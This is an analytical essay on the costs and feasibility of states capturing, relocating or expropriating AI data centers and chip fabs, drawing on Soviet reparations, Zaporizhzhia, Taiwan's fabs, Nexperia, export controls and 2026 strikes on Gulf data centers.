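AI chips are light for their value. An Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 chips and weighs roughly 1.4 metric tons. At that rate, the estimated 100,000 chips at OpenAI's Abilene site would weigh just under 2,000 metric tons with their racks, and a hundred trucks could carry them.

Reinstalling the racks is harder, because each draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which most older data centers lack. Together they would need about 170 megawatts, plus power for the cooling. The captor's engineers would also have to rebuild a network with many thousands of cables, where one bad connection can slow a whole training run. If the captor has no suitable hall, building one will probably take more than a year. A state that planned ahead could have a hall ready and might lose only a month or two.

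After the Second World War, the Soviet Union took apart much of the industry in its occupation zone in Germany. In Eckart and Roesler's *Die Wirtschaft im geteilten und vereinten Deutschland* (1999), the historian Rainer Karlsch estimates from Soviet lists that the Soviets dismantled about 3,400 plants. Arnold's *Demontagen in der SBZ und Berlin 1945-1948* (2005) counts about 3,470 sites, including those in Berlin, and more than 5 million metric tons of material.

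Moving it all overwhelmed the railways. In the summer of 1945, trains queued for 100 kilometers at the Polish-Soviet border, waiting to transfer their cargo to trains that fit the wider Soviet track, according to Lotysz's *Factories on rails*. The Soviets were also tearing up the zone's railways and had removed half the track by 1947.

Belarus, then a Soviet republic, kept detailed records of the reparations that arrived from Germany. *Reparations from Germany to Belarus during the 1945–1948 years* (Barabash, 2015) uses these records to count 21,602 rail wagons carrying 268,829 metric tons. At the same average load, the chips in the Abilene data center would fill about 160 wagons, fewer than half of the 349 that brought one cement works from Oppeln to the town of Krichev.

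The cement works arrived in Krichev on seven trains, one every two days, and there was nowhere to put it. Workers damaged much of the equipment while unloading it, and it rusted in the open. The party leadership reprimanded the director, and several other factories had the same trouble. Yet Barabash concludes that German plants laid the foundation for the republic's tractor, car and machine-tool industries, and that by the end of 1948 their equipment had helped bring output back to its 1940 level. Machine tools probably account for much of this success, because a lathe is useful even without the rest of its old factory. The Minsk bicycle factory alone received 1,055 machine tools.

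Fomin (2023), in *Post-war economy of the USSR*, calculates that domestic investment explains only 29.4 percent of the recovery of the Soviet Union as a whole. Fomin attributes the rest to outside help, mainly Allied wartime aid, reparations and transfers from occupied territory. The calculation does not separate the effect of captured machines from that of aid. The share attributed to outside help is also simply what domestic investment does not explain, so it could include gains from running the surviving factories harder.

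The Soviet removal of equipment from Manchuria, which Soviet troops occupied in August 1945, seems to have been less worthwhile. A photograph at the Truman Library (1946) documents the loss of four 50,000-kilowatt generators from the city of Fushun. Edwin Pauley, the American ambassador who investigated, estimated the damage to Manchuria at $2 billion and thought the Soviets had gained little, according to a December 1946 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Pauley was hardly neutral, because the United States and the Soviet Union were becoming rivals. But removing a power station's generators can easily do more damage than the generators are worth, because the factories that used the electricity also stop.

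Historians have better counts of the equipment taken from Germany and Manchuria than of the equipment that ran again. Some of it took years to install. The CIA's *Dismantling of the Leuna Plant, Merseburg, Germany* cites informants who left the Soviet Union in July 1948 and reported that workers there were still installing a heavy-water unit from the Leuna chemical works. The CIA's *Square Miles of Rusting Equipment* (1953) repeats a secondhand story that a returning prisoner of war had seen acres of machinery rusting beside a railway junction in 1951. That story is weak evidence, but it fits what happened at Krichev.

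Delay matters more for chips than for lathes, which are still good after three years in a dry crate. If chip rents fall by 15 to 30 percent a year, three years in storage would cost a captor 47 to 70 percent of the chips' value, based on the same formula and 5 percent discount rate as before.

The Soviets also took people to run the machines. Lotysz writes that they planned to move 150,000 technicians and skilled workers, and in October 1946 an American officer reported that some 10,000 were on trains heading east. Some had signed multi-year contracts, but many went against their will. A captor of AI chips could probably rely on its own engineers to run them.

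### Running a data center where it stands

A captor that leaves the chips in place doesn't have to move them but depends on local supplies, most urgently electricity. If the grid fails, batteries power the servers for a few minutes while the diesel generators start. At full load, a 100-megawatt center would burn roughly 160,000 gallons of diesel a day, or about 20 tanker truckloads, and sites rarely store more than a few days' supply. After that the captor needs grid power or, at sites with their own gas turbines, a working pipeline. If the cooling pumps stop, the chips shut down within minutes to prevent damage.

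A captor that wants the compute for itself depends less on network connections. Its engineers can bring training data and a model on hard drives, and a cluster can then train the model for weeks without the internet. But to rent the chips to customers elsewhere, the captor needs fiber-optic lines, which the telephone company or a neighboring country can cut.

The captor also needs control of the servers. Owners normally encrypt stored data, including model weights, and can make it unreadable in seconds by deleting the encryption keys. Deleting the keys doesn't damage the accelerators, but the servers also have administrator passwords, and some check at startup that the owner has approved their software. Engineers with physical access to a standard Nvidia server can usually reset it and reinstall everything, unless the owner has disabled the hardware remotely. Google and Amazon build many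 of their own servers and chips, such as Google's TPUs, with their own security controls and software. These are harder for an outsider to use than ordinary Nvidia machines, and an outsider might never get them working.

Once the servers accept new software, the captor can run them for a long time without help from Nvidia. Installed drivers keep working after updates stop, and engineers can copy open-source tools such as PyTorch from anywhere. The captor would eventually have trouble with new kinds of models and with faults that only Nvidia knows how to fix.

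The captor cannot order new accelerators, but it can shut down some racks and use their parts to repair others. It would have to do the same for pumps, power supplies and the optical parts that connect the servers. Because this reduces output gradually, these spare parts are less urgent than a replacement for a missing transformer, which can stop the whole site.

A large data center may need only one or two hundred permanent staff. Engineers from the captor's own data centers could replace most of them, but they would first have to learn how the site's power, cooling and cables are connected. Belarusian officials had detailed technical documents for the German machines they took, but a data center's owner can delete such documents along with the data.

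### What happened at Zaporizhzhia

No army has yet captured and run a large AI data center. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops took in March 2022, is a useful comparison because it also needs outside power, cooling water, parts and skilled workers. Russia was in some ways well suited to run the plant, since its six reactors are of Soviet design and Russia runs identical ones at home.

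For the first six months after Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Ukrainian staff kept some reactors running, and the electricity still went to Ukraine's grid. The last working reactor went into cold shutdown in September 2022, as The Kyiv Independent's *IAEA* (2022) reported, and the plant has supplied no electricity since. World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit* gives its capacity as 5.7 gigawatts, so at full power it could have produced about 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

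The Zaporizhzhia plant now consumes electricity, because even idle reactors and used fuel need cooling. It had ten power lines before the war, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's backup power line restored*. By October 2025, Ukrainian workers had repaired its lines 42 times and it had lost all outside power ten times, according to WTOP's *Off-site power is being restored to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, officials say* (2025). During the tenth outage, it had already run on diesel generators for weeks. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *20th blackout* (2026) reported the twentieth loss on June 20, 2026, so the plant lost power as often in nine months as in the previous three and a half years. It lost power again on August 1 and 4, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*.

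The plant also lacks enough water to run at full power. The reservoir beside it drained in June 2023, after an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, says eleven wells supply up to 270 cubic meters an hour, enough for reactors that are shut down, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Russia weighs grid link for ZNPP*. To allow full power, Rosatom is building a floating pumping station that can move up to 80,000 cubic meters an hour, about 300 times as much.

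Ukraine and Russia disagree about whether the plant has enough parts and staff. Pavlo Kovtoniuk, the head of Ukraine's nuclear company Energoatom, said that Russia lacked some of the equipment and spare parts to run it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rosatom rejected this and pointed to its own identical reactors. Three of the plant's reactors contain some American fuel from Westinghouse, however, which makes them less like Russia's. Energoatom also says that the plant is critically short of staff and slowly decaying. The Russian managers had 944 employees trained in maintenance and repair in 2025 and planned to train 1,100 in 2026.

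Ukrinform's *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant cannot be restarted under occupation* reports Energoatom's view that Russia cannot safely restart the reactors at all. Energoatom and Rosatom both have a stake in the question, since each wants control of the plant. But the plant's Russian-appointed head, Ramil Galiyev, said in December 2025 that even if the war ended at once, it could not restart until mid-2027, according to Aaj TV's *Zaporizhzhia power plant could restart in 18 months, head says* (2025). Russia's regulator has licensed two units, but the head of Rosatom says a restart has to wait until there is no military threat.

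A data center would be easier to restart than a nuclear plant. If its power fails for an hour, the operators restart the work from the last saved copy, and there is no risk of a meltdown. A captor could also accept failures that would be unacceptable at a nuclear plant. But twenty blackouts would still be expensive, and a power line from Russia would not have solved the problem. One Russian official said that such a line was technically possible but that the fighting would damage it like the others. Russia had the right expertise and still got nothing from the plant for four years, mainly because the front line ran close by. Germany's occupation of France was different because the fighting there ended in six weeks and most of the power grid survived.

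### The "Broken Nest" proposal for Taiwan's fabs

A fab is harder to keep running than a data center because it constantly uses up chemicals, gases and machine parts. Taiwan might also destroy its fabs before an invader reached them. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, recommends threatening to do so. McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so a threat to make the island costly to own might deter China better than a threat to defend it.

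Destroying TSMC's fabs would keep them out of Chinese hands and deprive China's own industry of its most important supplier. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. McKinney and Harris also propose sanctions on chip exports, missiles aimed at fabs on the mainland, and plans to evacuate Taiwanese engineers and give them refuge. They concede that no single measure would be enough.

This threat is hard to make believable, because once an invasion has started, the threat has failed to deter it, and carrying it out would mean the Taiwanese government destroying the country's most valuable company. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that an invasion would trigger. They also cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany attacked in the Second World War. Germany did not attack, but Sweden was already selling it the ore, so Germany had little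 need to. The Swedish case supports trade as a deterrent at least as well as it supports the threat of sabotage.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's own missile makers need advanced chips in wartime, and recommends a chip embargo on China instead. This objection is stronger for a long war than a short one, in which Taiwan would mostly fire missiles it already had. Governments can lift an embargo afterward, but it would leave the fabs standing, so it helps only if the fabs cannot run under Chinese control.

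### Whether China wants the fabs

Critics of the proposal also doubt that chips explain much of China's interest in Taiwan. Michael Turton, a Taipei Times columnist, argues in The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* that Chinese leaders claimed the island long before TSMC mattered and would still claim it if the company disappeared. A column in Taiwan News ranks chips below the Communist Party's hold on power, the navy's access to the Pacific and national pride. China's Taiwan Affairs Office responded to McKinney and Harris by denying that reunification was about TSMC.

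The denial is weak evidence, since a government that wanted the fabs would be unlikely to say so. The history is better evidence that China is unlikely to invade for the chips alone, though the fabs could still affect a close decision. Turton acknowledges that McKinney does not think TSMC is the reason China wants Taiwan. A threat to China's chip supply could also deter an invasion that had nothing to do with chips, if Chinese leaders cared enough about the economic damage. Turton thinks they would not, because the Party puts political control ahead of economic gain.

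### Whether the fabs could run after an invasion

In August 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force because an invasion would leave its factories "not operable". Turton agrees, and thinks the war would ruin the factories even without sabotage. Lithography machines that stand idle for even a few days collect dust and need extensive cleaning, and Turton has heard doubts that TSMC's staff could restore them without foreign help. During droughts, TSMC has trucked in over 150,000 tons of water a day, and in a war the government would probably requisition the trucks.

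Samsung's experience in Texas suggests that a chip factory can survive a shutdown if the right people and parts can get to it. A winter storm cut power to the company's Austin plant in February 2021, and the plant was close to normal production about six weeks later. But Samsung's suppliers were free to help, the roads were not under attack, and the plant did not use the most advanced kind of lithography.

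An invader could not count on a captured chip factory to keep working. Taiwan News notes that even if the buildings were intact, the invader would have to restore ports, power and water, along with the separate companies that test and package the chips. Many engineers would have fled or died. Japanese firms such as Resonac and Shin-Etsu Chemical supply materials for polishing and printing the wafers, and sanctions would stop those deliveries. The dispersed production that Brooks's theory describes is a greater obstacle than damaged machines, because the captor could repair some damage itself but could not quickly replace hundreds of suppliers.

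Planning to blow up the fabs gains Taiwan little if they would stop anyway, unless China could learn from the equipment inside. McKinney later argued that China could learn from the lithography machines and become nearly self-sufficient once it got through the first disruption, according to The National Interest. Engineers can learn something even from a broken machine, so demolition would still deny China that knowledge. But studying a machine would not give them all the skills of the people who make its mirrors and light source. Learning from the machines would also take years, and whatever China eventually built would compete with newer machines from ASML.

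### Buying the fabs under threat

China might do better to take control without an invasion. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario set in 2027 in which Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. Insurers warn ships away, and food and fuel run short. China promises TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments will be safe. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company. If Taiwan accepts, the exercises end.

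At those prices the stake would cost $153 billion, compared with $357 billion before the crisis. TSMC's value passed $1 trillion in 2025, so the real sums would be larger. The lower price matters less to China than getting factories that have never stopped running. The staff would still be at work, the machines would be clean, and the foreign suppliers might keep delivering. Collins and Erickson think the United States and its allies might not dare cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC, because their own companies need its chips. They compare this to American policymakers' reluctance to impose serious sanctions on Russian oil.

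If China captured TSMC's factories, the arrangement would resemble Germany's with Vichy France, but it would depend more on skilled workers cooperating. TSMC's engineers might quit, sabotage machines or stop making the extra effort that keeps production precise. Many executives are American citizens or have American children, and would hesitate to work for a Chinese-controlled company.

Taiwan could also make the purchase harder. Collins and Erickson suggest a "golden share", which would let the government veto a takeover, and employee shares that would become void if China gained control. American investors hold 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan, so American courts and regulators could try to block a forced sale. Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely. Still, the main objections to capturing a fab apply less to a purchase than to any invasion plan, as long as the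 foreign suppliers stay.

### What the Netherlands could not control at Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government learned that control of a company may be worth little when the next stage of production is in another country. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. On September 30, the government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive soon afterward.

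The Dutch government controlled Nexperia's headquarters and could rely on the courts, and nobody had damaged anything. But about 70 percent of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging. On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The Chinese branch told its employees they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the headquarters stopped sending it wafers. Within weeks, carmakers were warning of shutdowns, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China then began allowing some exports, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it.

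The Dutch government was trying to protect Nexperia, not to profit from it. Nexperia's chips are far simpler than accelerators and should be easier to replace, yet carmakers had trouble finding substitutes quickly. A captor of TSMC would face the same difficulty as the Dutch government, but with several countries at once. It could bargain with them only while the fabs kept running, so a coerced purchase would serve it better than an invasion.

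### How long a captor could do without each input

The estimates below are rough and vary from site to site. They assume that the building and its equipment survive the capture.

| Input | Data center | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A day or two on stored diesel | Almost no time; even a short power cut can ruin unfinished wafers |
| Cooling and water | Minutes if the pumps stop; days or weeks without fresh water | Hours to days |
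| Control of the machines | No useful work until engineers reset the servers, which may take weeks | No production until engineers can operate the machines |
| Skilled staff | Days to weeks | Days |
| Chemicals, gases and wafers | Needs few of these | Weeks to a few months |
| Spare parts | A year or more, by stripping some racks | Weeks to months for lithography machines |
| Software updates | Several years | Months, without the makers' help |
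| Packaging plants | Not needed | Weeks, until unfinished chips fill the storerooms |

A captor would get nothing from a data center without electricity, cooling and control of the servers. All three depend on people nearby or on engineers whom the captor can bring from home. Foreign suppliers matter later, and perhaps not very much. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and the captor replaced none, 81 percent would still be running after four years. If rents also fell by 17 percent a year, as Ornn's figures imply for the H100, each working chip would by then earn less than half of what it earned at the start, so the captor would lose more to obsolescence than to the lack of replacements.

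A captured chip factory would stop working within months unless its foreign suppliers kept supporting it. The captor could use the stored materials and finish some of the wafers already in production, but it would then need new deliveries from companies whose governments had probably just imposed sanctions. Stockpiling chemicals before the war would keep production going somewhat longer, but it would not provide the engineers who service the lithography machines.

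A captor also has to choose between running a data center in place and taking its chips away. If the country surrenders quickly and the grid still works, a data center left in place could produce useful compute within weeks. If the war goes on nearby, the site may lose power as often as the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has, and the captor would be better off moving the chips if it has somewhere else to power them.

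## Whether buying or renting compute costs less than seizing it

A captor that gets a data center running within weeks gains compute it might otherwise have bought or rented. Seizing the data center makes sense only if doing so costs less than the market price of that compute, or if nobody will sell. The example below is a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, about the size of OpenAI's site at Abilene.

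### What 100,000 accelerators cost

H100s rented for about $3 an hour in November 2026. At that price, a year's rent is

*100,000 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours = $2.6 billion*

Newer chips cost far more to rent. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $11.50 an hour per chip, or $10 billion a year for 100,000 chips. Since SpaceX cut its prices in November, smaller customers pay about the same, $10 to $12 an hour per Blackwell chip, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

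Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume lower prices in their Carnegie study, with 100 megawatts of compute earning nearly $200 million a month. SemiAnalysis estimates that 100 megawatts can run about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so 100,000 chips would earn about $5 billion a year at those prices.

A state with time and a willing seller could build the cluster itself. Builders commonly estimate around $50 billion per gigawatt, so the cluster, which would need about 200 megawatts, would cost roughly $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that chips, servers and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of such costs. An invader who took home the equipment but not the building would therefore save at most $8 billion.

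### What a war would cost the attacker

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modeled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. In the first year, China's GDP falls by 11 percent and the world economy loses about $10.6 trillion. The losses come from chip shortages, lost trade and panic in financial markets. The model assumes that all trade between the two countries stops and that American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, which stand in for sanctions of all kinds.

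Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in the German Marshall Fund collection *If China Attacks Taiwan*, put China's government deficits at nearly 9 percent of GDP, or around $1.5 trillion. That implies a GDP of about $17 trillion, so a fall of 11 percent would cost China about $1.8 trillion in one year.

The real cost could be higher or lower. The model leaves out deaths, lost ships and aircraft, and all losses after the first year. It also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons and that the United States joins the war, which is not certain. If the United States stayed out, China would probably lose less.

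Other governments could add to the cost of seizure by confiscating China's overseas assets. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest note in their chapter of the German Marshall Fund collection that China holds $3.1 trillion in such assets, much of it at risk in a war. If other governments took a tenth, China would lose $310 billion, enough to build 31 clusters of 100,000 chips each.

Wright and Vest also doubt that China could keep the costs down by fighting a small war. They expect investors to tolerate a good deal of escalation until war looks inevitable, and then to react sharply. They cite an estimate that a limited conflict would cost at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion, though other countries would bear part of that.

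### How much hardware would cover the cost

The next table shows how many chips China would have to capture intact to recover $1.8 trillion if it could run them as well as their owners did and had no other costs. The rental values use the multiples derived earlier from Ornn's price expectations, which are 4.5 years' rent for an H100 and 3.3 for a B200.

| How the captor values the chips | Value of 100,000 chips | Chips needed |
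|---|---|---|
| H100s, at $3 an hour | $11.8 billion | 15 million |
| Blackwell chips, at the price Google pays | $33 billion | 5.5 million |
| The cost of building a new cluster | $10 billion | 18 million |

The last row applies to a state that can buy chips, because such a state has no reason to value a captured cluster at more than the price of a new one. It would need to capture 180 sites the size of Abilene, together worth nearly two years of world investment in data centers at the 2026 rate. These sites would use about 37 gigawatts in total. For comparison, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction.

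The middle row better fits a state that cannot buy chips, but even 5.5 million chips would fill 55 data centers the size of the one in Abilene. That many would be hard to find. The United States had three-quarters of the world's AI compute in 2025. China had 14 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries combined.

A war over Taiwan would also make existing AI chips scarcer, so they might stop losing value for a while. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's production would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62 percent. Suppose the rent on Blackwell chips stayed level and 5 percent of them failed each year. At a 5 percent discount rate, 100,000 of them would be worth ten years' rent, or $100 billion. Covering the cost of the war would still take 1.8 million chips, or 18 sites the size of Abilene. A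 wartime financial crash would probably reduce demand for AI, which would make the chips worth less than this.

A war against a small country might cost far less than one over Taiwan, but it would also capture less. If the country had one cluster of this size, seizing it would be cheaper than buying one only if the whole war, including sanctions, cost less than $10 billion. Russia has spent more than $100 billion a year on its armed forces since 2023, enough to buy at least ten such clusters a year.

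On these figures, data centers are a poor reason to start a war, but they might be worth seizing for a government that has already decided to invade for political reasons. That government will pay for the war whether or not it takes the chips, so it only has to compare their value with the cost of guarding and running them.

### What the United States lets China buy and rent

The comparison so far has assumed that compute is for sale, but much of it is not for sale to China. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the restrictions several times.

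Chinese companies that US export controls barred from buying advanced Nvidia chips used to be able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Data centers in Southeast Asia did much of this business.

A new rule closed most of this route on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, said it wanted the controls on remote access to match those on shipping the chips. The rule regulates the hardware rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

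"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it calculates with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A Chinese company renting 100,000 H100s would have more than 130 times the limit. Splitting the order between several sites would not help if the sites share work over a network, because their totals count together.

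The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule was issued have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a license unless the buyer is American-owned.

After the rule, companies quickly delayed or canceled AI cloud business, $12.58 billion of it by SemiAnalysis's count (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That sum, which is more than Google pays SpaceX in a year, gives some idea of how much compute Chinese companies had been renting or planning to rent abroad.

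One large gap in American restrictions remained in early December. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese laboratory could get compute that way, but the American government could cut it off at any time. Copeland thinks buyers who expect to lose access are the most likely to fight.

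### What smuggled chips cost

Smugglers have supplied China on a large scale. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. At the power use assumed above, that is enough for about seven clusters of 100,000 chips each.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so most of the servers probably passed through other countries. Many could be ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI hardware costs that much. They estimate this trade at roughly $11 billion or more in 2026.

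A server in that price range usually holds eight accelerators, so the chips cost about $50,000 each, or $5 billion for 100,000. These prices are based on the values declared on customs forms, and the final buyer may have paid the smugglers much more. But even at four times the declared value, 100,000 smuggled chips would cost $20 billion, about one-ninetieth of the estimated first-year cost of a war over Taiwan.

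Smuggling may get harder. After the new rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related projects. A state that relies on smugglers also cannot choose when the chips arrive or expect Nvidia to repair them, though a state that seized chips would have the same trouble with repairs.

### Waiting for compute

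Even buyers unaffected by export rules had to wait for compute in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64. Some customers were competing to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour.

Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, also ran short of compute. It discouraged subscribers from using its models at busy times by counting use in those hours more heavily against their limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). It later eased the shortage by renting compute from a competitor.

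Building takes longer than renting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. In their model, each year of delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt center about $550 million, so waiting a year for the example cluster would cost about $1.1 billion. A captor would lose much more by leaving seized chips idle for a year, because those chips would lose value, whereas a delayed builder usually has no chips yet.

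Google apparently values speed more than the model assumes. Its contract costs about $30 billion over 33 months for 110,000 chips, while building a cluster of that size would cost roughly $11 billion before electricity and staff. A government that feared losing an arms race might pay even more to save a year. But an invasion might not save a year, because it takes time to prepare and fight, and then to get the captured chips running.

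The shortage had eased by late November, when SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep. According to TMTPost, SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour per chip, with delivery in early 2027. A customer allowed to rent them under American law could have half the example cluster within a few months for $2.2 billion a year.

### Companies that rent from their rivals

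SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceX had merged in February with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's and Google's. It had wanted to use Colossus 1 with its other data centers to develop Grok, but slow connections and mismatched chips made that difficult. A captor might have similar trouble joining a seized cluster to its own, even with its best engineers.

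SpaceX's business of renting out AI compute grew quickly. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that it brings in more than half of the company's revenue, while Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects. The owner of scarce chips evidently may prefer a rival's money to a small advantage over that rival, as Angell and Rosecrance would have expected.

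Realists can reply that these are American companies whose contracts courts can enforce. Anthropic could sue SpaceX for cutting it off in breach of contract, but China cannot sue the United States over an export rule. Commercial contracts do not always last long either. Starting in 2027, Google can leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). That mainly protects Google against falling prices. A government renting compute for its army would want to know how much notice the owner has to give.

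### When the host government takes the site

A government can seize a foreign-owned data center on its own territory with police and a court order, as it might seize any factory. This avoids the cost of a war, which would be the largest expense, so expropriation could be profitable even if conquest would not be.

The economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why foreign investors are often in a weak position after they build something such as a mine or oil field. Before construction, the host government needs their money and skill, so it offers low taxes and other favorable terms. Once the project is running, the investors cannot take it away. As local engineers learn to run it, the government needs the investors less, and it demands better terms or takes over. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

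Oil fitted the theory well. A field costs a great deal to develop, cannot move, and produces for decades with technology that changes slowly. Saudi Arabia acquired a quarter of Aramco from its four American owners in 1973 and the rest by 1980. It compensated them, and they kept buying the oil. Iran did worse when it nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951. The big oil companies boycotted it, and it could sell hardly any oil for two years.

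A data center gives its owner more lasting influence, because the host soon needs new chips. Suppose an oil field and a data center each earn $5 billion a year, and the host collects $500 million a year in tax from each. If it seizes them, it gets half the former earnings but no more tax. The oil income stays constant, while the income from the chips falls by 25 percent a year, close to the rate implied for the B200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the choices are worth:

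| | Oil field | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Keep taxing the owner | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Seize the site | $50 billion | $8.3 billion |

The host gains five times as much by seizing the oil field as by taxing it, but slightly more by taxing the data center than by seizing it. The data center result depends on the owner staying and replacing the chips as they age, and on the government being patient. At a discount rate of 20 percent, which might suit a government fighting for survival, the data center's taxes are worth $2.5 billion and seizing it is worth $5.6 billion.

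In 2022, after Western sanctions forced foreign leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, Russia let the airlines keep about 400 leased planes, worth roughly $10 billion. Planes need a steady supply of foreign parts, but Russia had already lost its legal supply, and returning the planes would not have restored it. The airlines kept many of them flying with smuggled parts and parts taken from other planes. An export ban can therefore remove the protection that chip owners have when a host country depends on them for the next generation of chips.

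### American data centers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is the most important test of Vernon's theory for compute. Amazon has data centers in the country, and OpenAI is expanding there with a large site called Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a government can more easily tax, inspect and negotiate with a company that has already sunk capital in its territory. It can also require the company to work with local partners and share knowledge. The Emirati state also controls the utilities, so it could cut off a data center's electricity without sending anyone to the site.

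The United States could retaliate strongly against a seizure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that foreign-run data centers in any country still depend on imported hardware, and that AI models fall behind without updates from their developers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored license requirements for countries including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If the Emirates seized one site, the American government could refuse licenses for any chips they wanted afterward. It could also freeze Emirati investments in American AI companies, and it provides much of the Gulf's military protection.

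The Emirates therefore have little reason to seize American data centers while new chips keep arriving. That could change if the United States stopped deliveries, or if Chinese chips became good enough to replace American ones. War could also make the owners' promises of further investment less believable, now that Iran has threatened Gulf data centers.

A host government seems more likely to raise electricity prices, impose new taxes or demand priority access to the chips than to seize them. Once the chips have arrived, the host can ask for somewhat more, because the owner would lose a good deal by shutting them down or moving them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a bloc hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could have something like OPEC's influence over oil if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline. A government can make that threat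 without knowing how to run a data center.

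## Why recent wars have destroyed data centers instead of capturing them

A host government can shut down a data center by cutting off its electricity, and an enemy can do it from hundreds of kilometers away. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers from the air, and none of them tried to capture one.

### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, as Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage.

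In September, Amazon said it could not restore resources and data held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Haranas adds that Amazon's whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

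Iran also threatened a much larger site, Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In April, its armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the construction site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were revising it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said that a network of data centers across the country would probably replace the single campus. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains.

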